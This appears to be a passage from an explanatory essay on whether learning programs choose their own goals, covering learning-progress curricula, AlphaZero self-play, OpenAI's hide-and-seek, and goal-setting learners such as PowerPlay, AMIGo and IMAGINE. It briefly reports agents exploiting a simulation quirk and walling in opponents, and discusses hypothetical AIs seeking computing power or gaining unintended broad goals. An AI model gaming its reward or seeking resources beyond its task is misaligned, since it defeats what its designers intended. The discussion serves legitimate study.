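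Actual programs only approximate this. Pappalardo and colleagues show that always practising the task with the greatest expected improvement is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and practising now does not change how much the learner can gain later. These conditions rarely hold together. The rules also often reward the absolute size of the change, so the rewards no longer add up to the net improvement. If the score for lifting fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and recovered, the learner would gain another 0.6 in reward despite ending where it began. Abel and Ho describe a similar problem with a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but does not penalise herself for slowing down. Her best policy is to keep slowing down and improving again. A simple selection rule does not plan ahead, so it will not make the learner lose a skill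 in order to regain it, but for the same reason it does not really maximise the criterion that the sceptic attributes to it.

Including the learner's own state in the description of the problem is a general technique. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses it to treat exploration as ordinary maximisation. In its example, a caterpillar can eat food that is certainly there, or accept a small penalty to visit a bush that may have better food. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future rewards, the visit is worth the penalty, because it can stay at the bush if it finds food there and otherwise return permanently to the certain food. Checking the bush then serves the same fixed objective as eating, which is to maximise total reward.

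How far the reduction extends depends on whether all goals can be expressed as rewards. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that, for any finite environment, some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest experience. For example, suppose a robot picks a left glove and then a right glove, each red or blue, and only the two policies that produce a matching pair are acceptable. If each choice earns its own reward, the combined total for red-red and blue-blue equals the combined total for red-blue and blue-red, so the matching pairs cannot both score higher than both mixed pairs.

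This is only a small problem for the sceptic, because it goes away once the state includes the colour of the first glove. Bowling and colleagues show that extending the reward's inputs to the whole history lets it express any preferences that meet four standard conditions of rational choice. A reward that depends only on the latest experience requires a fifth condition, roughly that adding the same experience to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor.

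Some goals do not meet even the four standard conditions. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected battery charge at 10 per cent or more and, subject to that, deliver as many parcels as it can. Route 1 delivers 50 parcels and leaves 8 per cent charge, while route 2 delivers 30 and leaves 10 per cent, so route 2 is better. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot takes its chosen route or a short one that delivers 10 parcels and leaves 14 per cent. Choosing route 1 now gives an average of 30 parcels and 11 per cent, and choosing route 2 gives 20 parcels and 12 per cent. Both meet the requirement, so route 1 is better. This reversal violates independence, the standard condition that mixing the same third option into both choices must not change which is better. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that no single reward,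 maximised on average, can represent such goals. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping reward functions altogether, partly because maximising a single number makes a program's behaviour hard to interpret.

These results show that a system can have goals without being a reward maximiser. The program with the cubes is not such an exception, because total learning progress is already an expected sum of rewards.

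A better reason to be wary of the reduction is that it can be very easy to make. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any deterministic policy without memory can be presented as reward maximisation, by assigning a reward of +1 whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A reward function constructed this way after the fact does not explain why the system behaves as it does, so the algebra alone would prove very little. The sceptic's case is strong because designers did write learning progress into the selection rule, and the program's choices depend on it.

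### A criterion that names no outcome

One can accept the reduction and reply that the criterion it produces specifies no particular outcome. "Win at chess" specifies how the game should end, but "make learning progress" does not specify lifting or any other arrangement of cubes, so nobody could deduce from it that the arm would take up lifting without also knowing the arm's history. Two copies of the same program might practise different things because one happened to get a good grip on a cube early on.

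This reply needs some care, because many fixed objectives are also indefinite. A trader told to make money might buy wheat, which the instruction did not mention, but buying wheat is still only a subgoal. Chess programs are not told which checkmate to aim for either. The trader's wheat produces money, which she can count without mentioning wheat. Learning progress is different because progress at lifting consists in getting better at lifting, not in a further product of it, so lifting is less like a means to progress than an instance of it.

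The reply successfully defends the claim that the program picked its goal, because nobody assigned lifting to it and its designers may be surprised by what it takes up. It also shows that calling lifting a "subgoal" hides a difference from the maze, where the designers had already chosen the outcome that reaching the junction would serve. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a version of the teacher whose reward depends on how soon the student reaches a set standard on one target task. In that version the criterion does specify an outcome, and every other task is a subgoal in the full sense.

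The reply does not show that the program chose the standard by which goals compete. Designers wrote that standard, and in the simpler programs they also wrote the list of goals and the tests. The reply also does not show that the program is attached to any particular goal. If lifting stalls at 60 per cent while pushing starts to improve, the program switches to pushing, however useful reliable lifting would be. A child who wants to do a handstand, by contrast, may practise for several weeks without improving. A sceptic could also reduce the child's choice to drives that evolution supplied, so such a reduction does not by itself show that the program's choice was unreal.

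### Goals that have never succeeded

In the example, neither program quite does what the child does. The planner works towards stacking, which it has never managed, but its designers gave it a reason to. The other program chooses lifting for itself, but it already succeeds at lifting 30 per cent of the time. Programs like the second tend to avoid goals like stacking because most learning methods can't help a program improve at a goal it has never reached and that gives no partial credit.

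In one common family of trial-and-error learning methods, the program compares each attempt's reward with the average. It makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. If 20 attempts at stacking a cube all score 0, every attempt equals the average, so the policy does not change. The test gives the same score to an attempt that leaves the cube a millimetre out of place and one that knocks it off the table.

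The selection rule has the same difficulty. Estimated progress at stacking is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for an impossible goal. Pappalardo and colleagues note that past progress gives no basis for choosing among tasks at which the learner has never progressed, even if practice would now help with one and not another.

If the program acts at random, it will rarely succeed at a long task. Matiisen and colleagues note that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps before a reward. If a task takes ten steps, with four options at each and only one correct sequence, random choice succeeds about once in a million attempts. With twenty steps, it succeeds about once in a trillion.

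Experiments support this. Matiisen and colleagues trained a program to navigate mazes in the video game Minecraft. The hardest maze had four rooms separated by walls and lava. A program that trained only on that maze made no progress, while one that practised a changing mixture of easier and harder mazes learned to solve it. Forestier and colleagues built a Minecraft course where the learner had to fetch a pickaxe, break blocks with it and then push a cart. Programs acting at random never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes, and neither did programs that pursued only goals involving the cart. The intermediate steps were much easier to discover one at a time. When learners practised moving around, they found the pickaxe in about 10 per cent of episodes. Practising with the pickaxe led them to break blocks about 1 per cent of the time, and practising with the blocks led them to the cart about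 8 per cent of the time.

Designers can supply the missing signal in several ways. They can give partial credit, such as for moving the cube closer to its place, but they must also penalise moving it away, or the program may learn to go back and forth like the runner. Hindsight learning lets a program learn from failures, but a program that has never got one cube on top of another has no accidental successes at stacking to learn from. Pappalardo and colleagues use the language model to judge which other skills a learner should have before practising a task directly is likely to help.

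The problem also affects how designers set the criterion. Matiisen and colleagues considered rewarding their teacher only for the student's performance on the final task. But the student might have no success on that task at first, which would leave the teacher without a useful signal, so they rewarded progress on all the tasks instead. Designers may therefore choose a criterion that doesn't specify an outcome even when they have a particular one in mind.

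Choosing some goals at random also helps. In the example, about one attempt in fifteen goes to stacking this way. If practice at lifting has meanwhile raised the success rate at stacking to 50 per cent, the program will probably succeed at stacking within two or three tries. Its estimate of progress at stacking then jumps and it starts to practise stacking much more often, but by then stacking is no longer beyond its competence.

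## Game programs that learn by playing themselves

A beginner who plays chess only against grandmasters loses every game. A learning program that did the same would score −1 each time and, like the robot arm that never stacks a cube, couldn't tell its better attempts from its worse ones. Self-play avoids this problem by having the program play against itself or a copy of itself. Every game that isn't a draw then has a winner and a loser, and the program can learn from the difference. The best-known examples are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017.

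### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, started by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a version that used no human games. It had the rules of Go and a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The researchers set these weights at random, so the program's first games were random too.

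The network takes a board position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

θ stands for the weights, p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search rather than simply playing the move that p favours. The search simulates possible continuations (1,600 in the first experiment), and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions that the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with P = 0.4 therefore starts with four times the bonus of a move with P = 0.1, but after three visits the two bonuses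 are equal if the search has not yet tried the second move. As a result, the search tries promising moves first without ignoring the rest.

After the simulations, the program picks its move using new probabilities, π, which are higher for moves that the search visited more often. These usually lead to much better moves than p would because they take account of what might happen next. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules then give a result z for each side, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

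Training adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.6 and that player went on to win, the penalty is 0.16, and if the player lost, it is 2.56. The term with π and p gets smaller as p moves closer to π, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as becoming its own teacher.

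A program that learns by playing itself can improve in small steps. AlphaGo Zero replaced the network that generated its games whenever a newer network won 55 per cent of the games between them. That is an advantage of about 35 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. Twenty such steps would add up to about 700 points, and if Elo ratings predicted results exactly, the last network would beat the original about 98 per cent of the time.

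### Results from 2017 and later programs

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took about 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

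AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but the program learned them only late in training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

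In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to three games. Their program, AlphaZero, allows for draws and updates a single network continually, without the 55 per cent test. They trained a separate network from random weights for each game, then ran 100-game matches against leading programs.

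| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, over a thousand a second for chess. In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

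AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead searches using a model of the game that it learns itself. The model predicts rewards, good moves and likely results. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned to play dozens of Atari video games.

DeepMind has since adapted the method to problems outside games. AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices by treating the search as a game for one player. AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned to prove mathematical statements in a formal language that a computer can check. By 2026 researchers were also using self-play to train language models, sometimes by having one copy of a model set tasks for another. MuZero learned how a game works, whereas AlphaZero's designers had supplied that information. But in MuZero,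 AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, the designers still decided what would count as success.

### A harder opponent and the same test

An untrained AlphaZero would lose almost every game to Stockfish. When it plays itself, however, its average score is zero throughout training, because whatever one side gains the other loses. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner does, so the program always has an opponent it can beat about half the time.

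The program's results against itself do not show whether it is improving, so Silver and colleagues had to measure its progress by playing different versions of it against each other and against other programs.

The test of success never changes. Checkmate scored +1 for the winner in AlphaZero's first game of chess and in its last, and the program could not change this.

AlphaZero therefore fails the first of the three tests for a self-set goal beyond current competence, which is that the system selected the goal, because its designers chose winning. AlphaZero chooses openings only as a means to win. It takes up an opening when its search and network favour it, and drops it when they favour another. The openings it played most often changed during training, and one could see this as selecting what to practise, but AlphaZero did not make mastering an opening its goal, as a human player might.

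Whether AlphaZero meets the test of low initial success depends on how we describe its goal. Its success rate against strong players was close to zero at the start, while its rate against its current self was always about half. Beating strong players seems the more useful description here because the program lacked that ability and then gained it, although it never played a strong outside opponent in training.

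AlphaZero passes the test of effort if "the system" includes the training procedure. In training, every game and every change to the weights serves to improve its results. If the designers swapped the scores for a win (+1) and a loss (−1), the same procedure would train it to lose.

### Hide-and-seek

Chess and Go leave little room for a program to do something that looks like taking up a new goal, but an experiment at OpenAI left more. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built a simulated play area with walls, boxes and two ramps, and placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in it. The same policy controlled all the players, and each acted on what it could see. Players could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

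Each game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. In each of the other 144, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Players also received a penalty for leaving the play area, but nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

At first, the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. After another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

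The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let a player push itself along even while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Nobody told the players to use tools, but the designers made tool use possible by providing boxes that could block a line of sight, ramps high enough for climbing over walls, a locking action, and a quiet period for building. The variety of layouts also mattered. When the researchers removed the walls, fixed the starting positions and had one hider play one seeker, only two of the six stages appeared. Baker and colleagues say the players would probably not get beyond the sixth stage in this environment.

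The researchers compared self-play with a method that rewards a program for reaching situations it has rarely been in. Under that method, the program moved boxes a lot when the researchers counted only the boxes' positions as part of the situation, but much less when they also counted rotation and speed, or everything the players observed. The method therefore required the researchers to decide which features of the world were interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opposing team gave players a reason to move boxes.

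### Whether building a shelter was a goal

The hiders closed themselves inside a shelter. Often each hider fetched its own box, and teams of two or three locked more boxes than a single hider could. It is natural to say that they were trying to build a shelter, although nothing in the experiment tested whether one was finished. The reward depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider, so a hider out of sight behind a wall scored just as well as one in a shelter.

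Variants of the game help show how closely building depended on the reward. In one, hiders could also score by eating food in the middle of the area, but only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build their shelter around the food. In another, each piece of food disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a shelter large enough to enclose the square, but when its sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

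In a third variant, seekers gained points and hiders lost points whenever a seeker collected food. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes.

These variants suggest that shelters were a means of scoring. When the rewards changed, the players learned to build in different places, at different sizes, or around their opponents. But the researchers trained new players for each variant, so the evidence does not show what hiders that already built shelters would have done if shelters had suddenly stopped helping them. They might have kept building out of habit, at least until further training changed them.

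Baker and colleagues also tested whether players trained in hide-and-seek could learn to build a shelter around a cylinder. These players reached the same final score as players trained from scratch but learned slightly more slowly. If hide-and-seek had given them a general aim of building shelters, we would expect them to learn faster. But the researchers had reset the last layer of the network before the test, and they suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. The result is therefore weak evidence about goals, although it suggests that the players had learned something quite specific.

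Building a shelter is probably best described as a strategy for a fixed objective, or as a subgoal if the players represented the finished shelter in some way. The experiment did not measure whether they did. The shelter resembles the trader's wheat more than the robot arm's lifting. Its purpose was to keep the team hidden, and one can count the time steps a team spends hidden without referring to boxes.

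There is also no sign that the hiders were trying to build a shelter before they were able to. The learning method strengthens actions that lead to better results than expected, so the hiders presumably first pushed boxes into useful places by accident, and these partial successes gradually made building more common. A child who decides to do a handstand, by contrast, has the goal before any success.

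### Whether AlphaZero could acquire other goals

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that AlphaZero could not by itself come to pursue anything other than its game, however strong it became. They are disputing the idea, which they attribute to Bostrom, that a specialised program might become a general agent, able to act in many kinds of situation, as a by-product of getting better at its task.

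They start from a common philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. A system desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about, which does not imply that it has feelings. Beliefs guide a system towards the outcomes it desires, but improving its beliefs does not give it any desires.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it leads to a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, and to other desires when the rabbit has other beliefs. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces in a winning position is unproductive because it leads only to desires about the board. They say AlphaZero does not desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would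 try to persuade people to play against it.

Their argument for why AlphaZero is stuck with chess has two main steps. The first is that experience can correct beliefs but cannot supply desires. Someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking will not make her want rain unless she already wants something connected with it, such as for her garden to grow. New desires must therefore come from old ones, unless something outside the system supplies them. The second step is that a derived desire is no more productive than its source. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3 from its desire for a winning position, but it could not derive the desire for a winning position from the desire to move the pawn. A system that has only unproductive desires will therefore never arrive at productive ones on its own.

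They allow two exceptions. Programmers can give a system productive desires, and natural selection gave them to animals, though that took billions of years. They also accept that a system might have a broad desire from the start and be harmless only because it knows very little. Their example, Iron Ore AI, wants to produce pig iron and becomes dangerous when it learns how much ore lies under people's homes. They think nobody is likely to build such a system by mistake.

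The second step is doubtful, because a means can be useful far beyond the end that first made it attractive. A student who wants only to pass one exam might set out to improve her memory. A machine that wanted a winning chess position, and knew enough about computers, might seek more computing power, which would help it with almost anything. AlphaZero has no beliefs about computers and no way to act on them, so it will not do this. But on Jebari and Lundborg's own definition, a desire for a winning position would lead to more varied behaviour as the system's beliefs grew.

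They could answer that AlphaZero does not really have such an open-ended desire. They make a similar point about robot vacuum cleaners, which seem to want a clean room but follow narrow rules, such as changing direction after bumping into something. This may also be true of AlphaZero, but then it stays with chess because of how its designers built it, and we do not need a general law about where desires come from to explain that.

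Another reply challenges the first step. A program that learns to play the strategy game StarCraft starts with random weights and plausibly has no desires. After training, it acts in order to win. It had no earlier desire from which to derive the desire to win, which came instead from the changes training made to its weights. A system can therefore gain a desire by being modified as well as by working out what would serve its existing desires, and a limit on what it can work out need not limit what modification can produce.

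Jebari and Lundborg can say that training is one of the outside influences they allow for. Whether it is depends on what counts as part of the system. Training is an outside influence if AlphaZero is just the network and the search. If AlphaZero also includes its training procedure, then it modifies itself using games it generated. Their claim that a specialised program cannot become general by itself is much easier to defend under the narrower definition, but it then leaves open whether training could make the program general.

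A more modest claim about programs like AlphaZero still holds. AlphaZero's network takes in board positions and outputs moves and evaluations, and all its training serves to make it better at one game, so nothing in the process favours goals outside that game. Even its skill does not carry over to other games. In *Learning to Play*, a book on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2020) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The argument is much less reassuring about a system that trains on many kinds of task, because training might give it broad goals that nobody intended.

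Such goals would be new, but the system would not necessarily have chosen them. To choose a goal, a system needs at least two candidates and a way to pick between them. AlphaZero has only ever had one goal, winning, so it did not choose it, and the StarCraft program did not choose to pursue winning either.

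## Game and robot learners built to invent their own goals

Unlike AlphaZero, some learning programs choose between goals. Researchers have built them since about 2011, hoping that practice on tasks the programs set themselves would produce skills useful elsewhere. Most of these programs are tiny by 2026 standards, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their designs are still relevant to the question because each specifies how a goal is proposed and which agent must then reach it.

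### Inventing a task together with its solution

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that searches for problems and solutions at the same time. The program keeps a solver and a list of the tasks the solver has learned. It tries pairs made up of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver succeeds at both the new task and every task on the list. Then it looks for the next pair.

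In PowerPlay, a task can be anything a computer can state and check, such as giving a certain answer to a certain input or steering a robot to a certain place. It can also be an old task with a tighter limit on time or memory. At first, even copying an input to the output can count as a new task, but only until the solver can do it. The search favours pairs of new tasks and solver changes that are quick to find and check, so PowerPlay tends to add the easiest unsolved task next.

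In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the method on two small problems. In one, a neural network labelled every point in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to flip the label of one point while keeping the labels of all the points the network had already learned. In round m of the search, a candidate written as a string of ℓ bits got at most 2^(m−ℓ) steps, so a 3-bit candidate got up to 128 steps in round 10 and 256 in round 11. The network first divided the square with a straight line, but the boundary became increasingly curved as the tasks a straight line could solve ran out.

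In the other experiment, a network moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it learned 67 new sequences of movements, the longest taking 27 steps. The other 273 of the run's 340 self-made tasks simplified the network. On average, a new skill changed only 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, because small changes disturb fewer old skills and so take less time to check. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that such play would make a program quicker at tasks that people set, but they did not test this.

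PowerPlay adds a task to its list only when its new solver can already do the task and its old solver could not, so the list never contains an unsolved task. In the photograph experiment, an extreme case, the target was an internal state of the network, and the program used whatever state the altered network happened to stop in.

The point-labelling experiment is a little closer to pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. Each candidate task specified its target label before any training, and the program then trained the network towards that label for as long as the budget allowed. If this failed, the program could return to the same candidate in the next round with twice as many steps. So for a short time it worked towards something it could not yet do. But it dropped all unfinished attempts as soon as any candidate succeeded, and only the successes went on the list.

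### Setting a task by doing it

Another way to ensure that a task is possible is to carry it out before assigning it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split a learner into two policies, Alice and Bob, that control the same body, such as a figure in a maze. Alice moves around, perhaps opening a door or switching off a light, and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the maze resets and Bob has to reach the state Alice ended in. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts from that state and has to undo what Alice did.

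If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ × t_B,

where γ is now just a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that was left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60γ. If Alice takes 30 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only 20γ. If Alice takes 10 and Bob manages in 15, Alice earns 5γ. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot do. A task that takes Alice 40 steps or more earns nothing even when Bob fails, so the formula also limits how ambitious the tasks can be.

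Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analyze this setup in a simple world with finitely many states and no chance events, where episodes can start in any state. They consider the point at which neither Alice nor Bob could get more reward by changing policy alone. Alice's reward must then be zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice at some task and could increase his own reward by speeding up. Bob must also be taking the shortest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could increase her reward by demonstrating a shorter one. At that point, Alice can no longer set Bob a task beyond his competence.

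The tasks gradually became harder during training. In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then learned to set tasks involving one object, and later two and three. This practice helped the learner master a separate task, reaching a flag behind the door, much faster. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to escape, training on the task alone failed. Self-play worked about as well as the leading exploration methods of the time.

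Self-made tasks helped less when they taught Bob the wrong habit. Bob had to switch the light on to reach the flag, but if the light was usually on when Alice started, Alice tended to switch it off, and in the repeat version Bob learned to do the same. Alice's rule doesn't account for whether a task will be useful later.

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI applied the method to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around on a table, and Bob, starting from the original layout, had to reproduce the result. Alice earned 1 point for a valid goal, which required moving at least one object without knocking any off the table, and 5 points if Bob failed. Alice lost 3 points for leaving objects outside a set area.

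The researchers then tested Bob on tasks they had designed themselves and left out of the training, including pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks. Bob learned all four. A policy that trained directly on the four tasks made no progress, and one given a carefully designed sequence of easier versions never learned to lift or stack. In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of many shapes, Bob could often set a table or solve simple puzzles, but had trouble stacking more than three blocks in the right order.

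Bob's success depended heavily on Alice's demonstrations. Whenever Bob failed at a goal, the training also pushed Bob to copy the movements Alice had used to reach it. Without this copying, Bob failed every test task with blocks, so training Bob on goals known to be possible was not enough.

When the goal is set, Bob clearly lacks the skill to reach it. Alice's position is harder to describe, because Alice has just reached the goal state but did not aim for it in particular. Alice's policy receives no description of a target, and Plappert and colleagues note that Alice may arrive at the final state by accident. The state becomes a goal only when Alice stops and Bob has to reproduce it, so Bob does not choose the goal.

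If we count the two policies as one system, that system chose a goal it had reached once but could not reliably reach again. The child is in a similar position, because she has seen an older girl do a handstand and knows it can be done and roughly what it looks like. But she picked the handstand from among the things she had seen, whereas Bob has to attempt whatever Alice did last.

### Rewarding a teacher for the student's effort

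In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) object that asymmetric self-play can only propose goals that one of the policies has already reached. Their own "teacher" network proposes goals without ever acting in the world. It receives the starting layout of a grid of tiles and picks one tile that a "student" policy must change before the episode ends, for example by stepping on it, picking up an object there or opening a door. The teacher can pick a tile in a locked room that the student has never entered.

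The teacher receives a reward of 0.7 if the student reaches the goal in at least t* steps, and a penalty of 0.3 if the student reaches it sooner or not at all. Whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row, taking more than t* steps each time, t* goes up by one. The teacher then has to find harder goals to keep being rewarded.

Suppose the student reaches a certain tile, slowly, with probability q and otherwise fails. Under this rule, the teacher's average reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q), or q − 0.3. The teacher therefore gains from proposing the tile only if the student succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time, and gains most if the student always reaches it, but slowly. If the student always fails, the teacher loses 0.3 every time. So AMIGo's teacher learns to avoid goals beyond the student's current competence and to favour ones that take the student a long time.

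The teacher can still propose such goals, especially early in training, before it has learned what the student can do. It also has to keep trying harder tiles as t* rises. In one run, it first chose tiles close to the student, then ones that required crossing rooms and opening doors, and eventually ones that required clearing obstacles out of the way.

Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six puzzles in which the student had to find keys, open doors and reach a particular object. The reward was close to 1 for a fast solution and 0 for no solution. On the three easier puzzles, AMIGo averaged between 0.83 and 0.93, about the same as the best rival methods. On the three harder ones, it averaged 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while the best rival method scored 0.23 on one and zero on the other two. The reverse version of asymmetric self-play scored zero on all six.

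Scores on the harder puzzles varied a lot between training runs. The average of 0.17 has a standard deviation of 0.34 over five runs, which is exactly what one run scoring 0.85 and four scoring zero would give. AMIGo could therefore solve the hardest puzzle, but probably did so in only one run.

The teacher also earned a reward when the student solved the puzzle, and another for picking tiles whose contents changed from one episode to the next. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) later extended the method to goals described in words, while keeping the penalty for goals the student never reaches.

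### A robot that picks what to practise with

Alice and the AMIGo teacher set goals for another policy. In the experiments by Forestier and colleagues, a single learner picks the goal and tries to reach it. Besides the Minecraft course with the pickaxe and the cart, they used a real robot that sat in front of two joysticks. The left joystick controlled nothing, and the right one controlled a second, smaller robot that could push a ball around an arena. Moving the ball fast enough turned on a light, and a sound played when the ball hit the edge.

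For each attempt, the robot picked an object and then a path for that object to follow over the next five seconds. It searched its memory for the movement whose result had come closest to that path, varied the movement slightly and tried it. It then stored the result, which might help with other goals later.

The robot did not know which objects it could affect. It could learn to control only seven of fifteen things, including its own hand, the light and the sound. The other eight included a toy out of reach and two simulated objects that moved at random "like a cat and a dog". Even for the objects it could control, many paths were impossible because they required moving too fast. In the researchers' simpler example, a learner might try to push a ball 100 units across an arena only 10 units wide.

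Each run lasted 5,000 attempts. Robots that made random movements explored many positions of their hand but little else. Robots that aimed only at moving the ball did no better than the random ones, because they kept trying to move it before they could work the joysticks. Only robots that practised with many objects discovered the light and the sound.

The left joystick controlled nothing, but trying to move it helped the robot reach the right one. When the robot was trying to move its hand in a certain way, it bumped the left joystick in about 10 per cent of attempts but almost never touched the right one. When it was trying to move the left joystick, it touched the right one about 5 per cent of the time. When it was trying to move the right joystick, it moved the small robot about 15 per cent of the time. An engineer who cared only about the ball would have had no obvious reason to let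 the robot play with the left joystick.

Forestier and colleagues compared choosing the object at random with usually choosing it by learning progress, the recent change in competence. Both methods explored about equally well, and far better than the alternatives. The experiment gives no sign that the learning-progress rule was needed, though with only three runs of each method, a modest difference could easily have been missed. The main benefit seems to have come from having many different goals.

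The rule based on learning progress seldom picked objects that the robot had never moved, but it made one choice in five at random. With 15 objects, this gave each one at least about 60 attempts per run, however unlikely success seemed. When the robot picked a goal involving an object it had never moved, it made the best attempt it could and nearly always failed.

This barely meets the three tests for a self-set goal beyond current competence. The robot selected the goal, could not reach it, and chose its movement to get as close as possible. But the effort lasted only five seconds. The robot then picked another object and path, and it had no way to decide to keep the old one. It got better at moving the ball over several hours, but mostly by trying to do other things.

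The engineers also supplied the list of objects and the measure of how close a result came to the goal. Forestier and colleagues' later version still uses predefined operations to build goals, though the paper says a learner could in principle learn them.

### Goals composed in words

A robot that picks a path at random can easily pick one that nobody has ever seen. A learner can invent new goals more selectively with language, by recombining words it already understands. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) introduced IMAGINE, a learner that does this.

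IMAGINE starts with no goals in words, so it acts at random. At the end of each episode, a simulated partner describes what happened, and the descriptions become goals that IMAGINE can pursue in later episodes. IMAGINE also makes new goals by recombining the descriptions it has heard. For example, if it has heard about growing an animal, grasping an animal and grasping a plant, it might come up with the goal of growing a plant. It picks its goals from both the descriptions it has heard and the ones it has made up.

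In this case, the learner has the goal before anyone has shown it how to reach it. In IMAGINE's world, animals grow when they get food or water, but plants grow only with water. A learner that has grown only animals will reasonably try both food and water on plants, and half of its guesses will be wrong. If it sets itself the goal of growing plants, it can practise and find out that only water works. The same kind of recombination can also produce the goal "grow a chair", which is impossible in that world.

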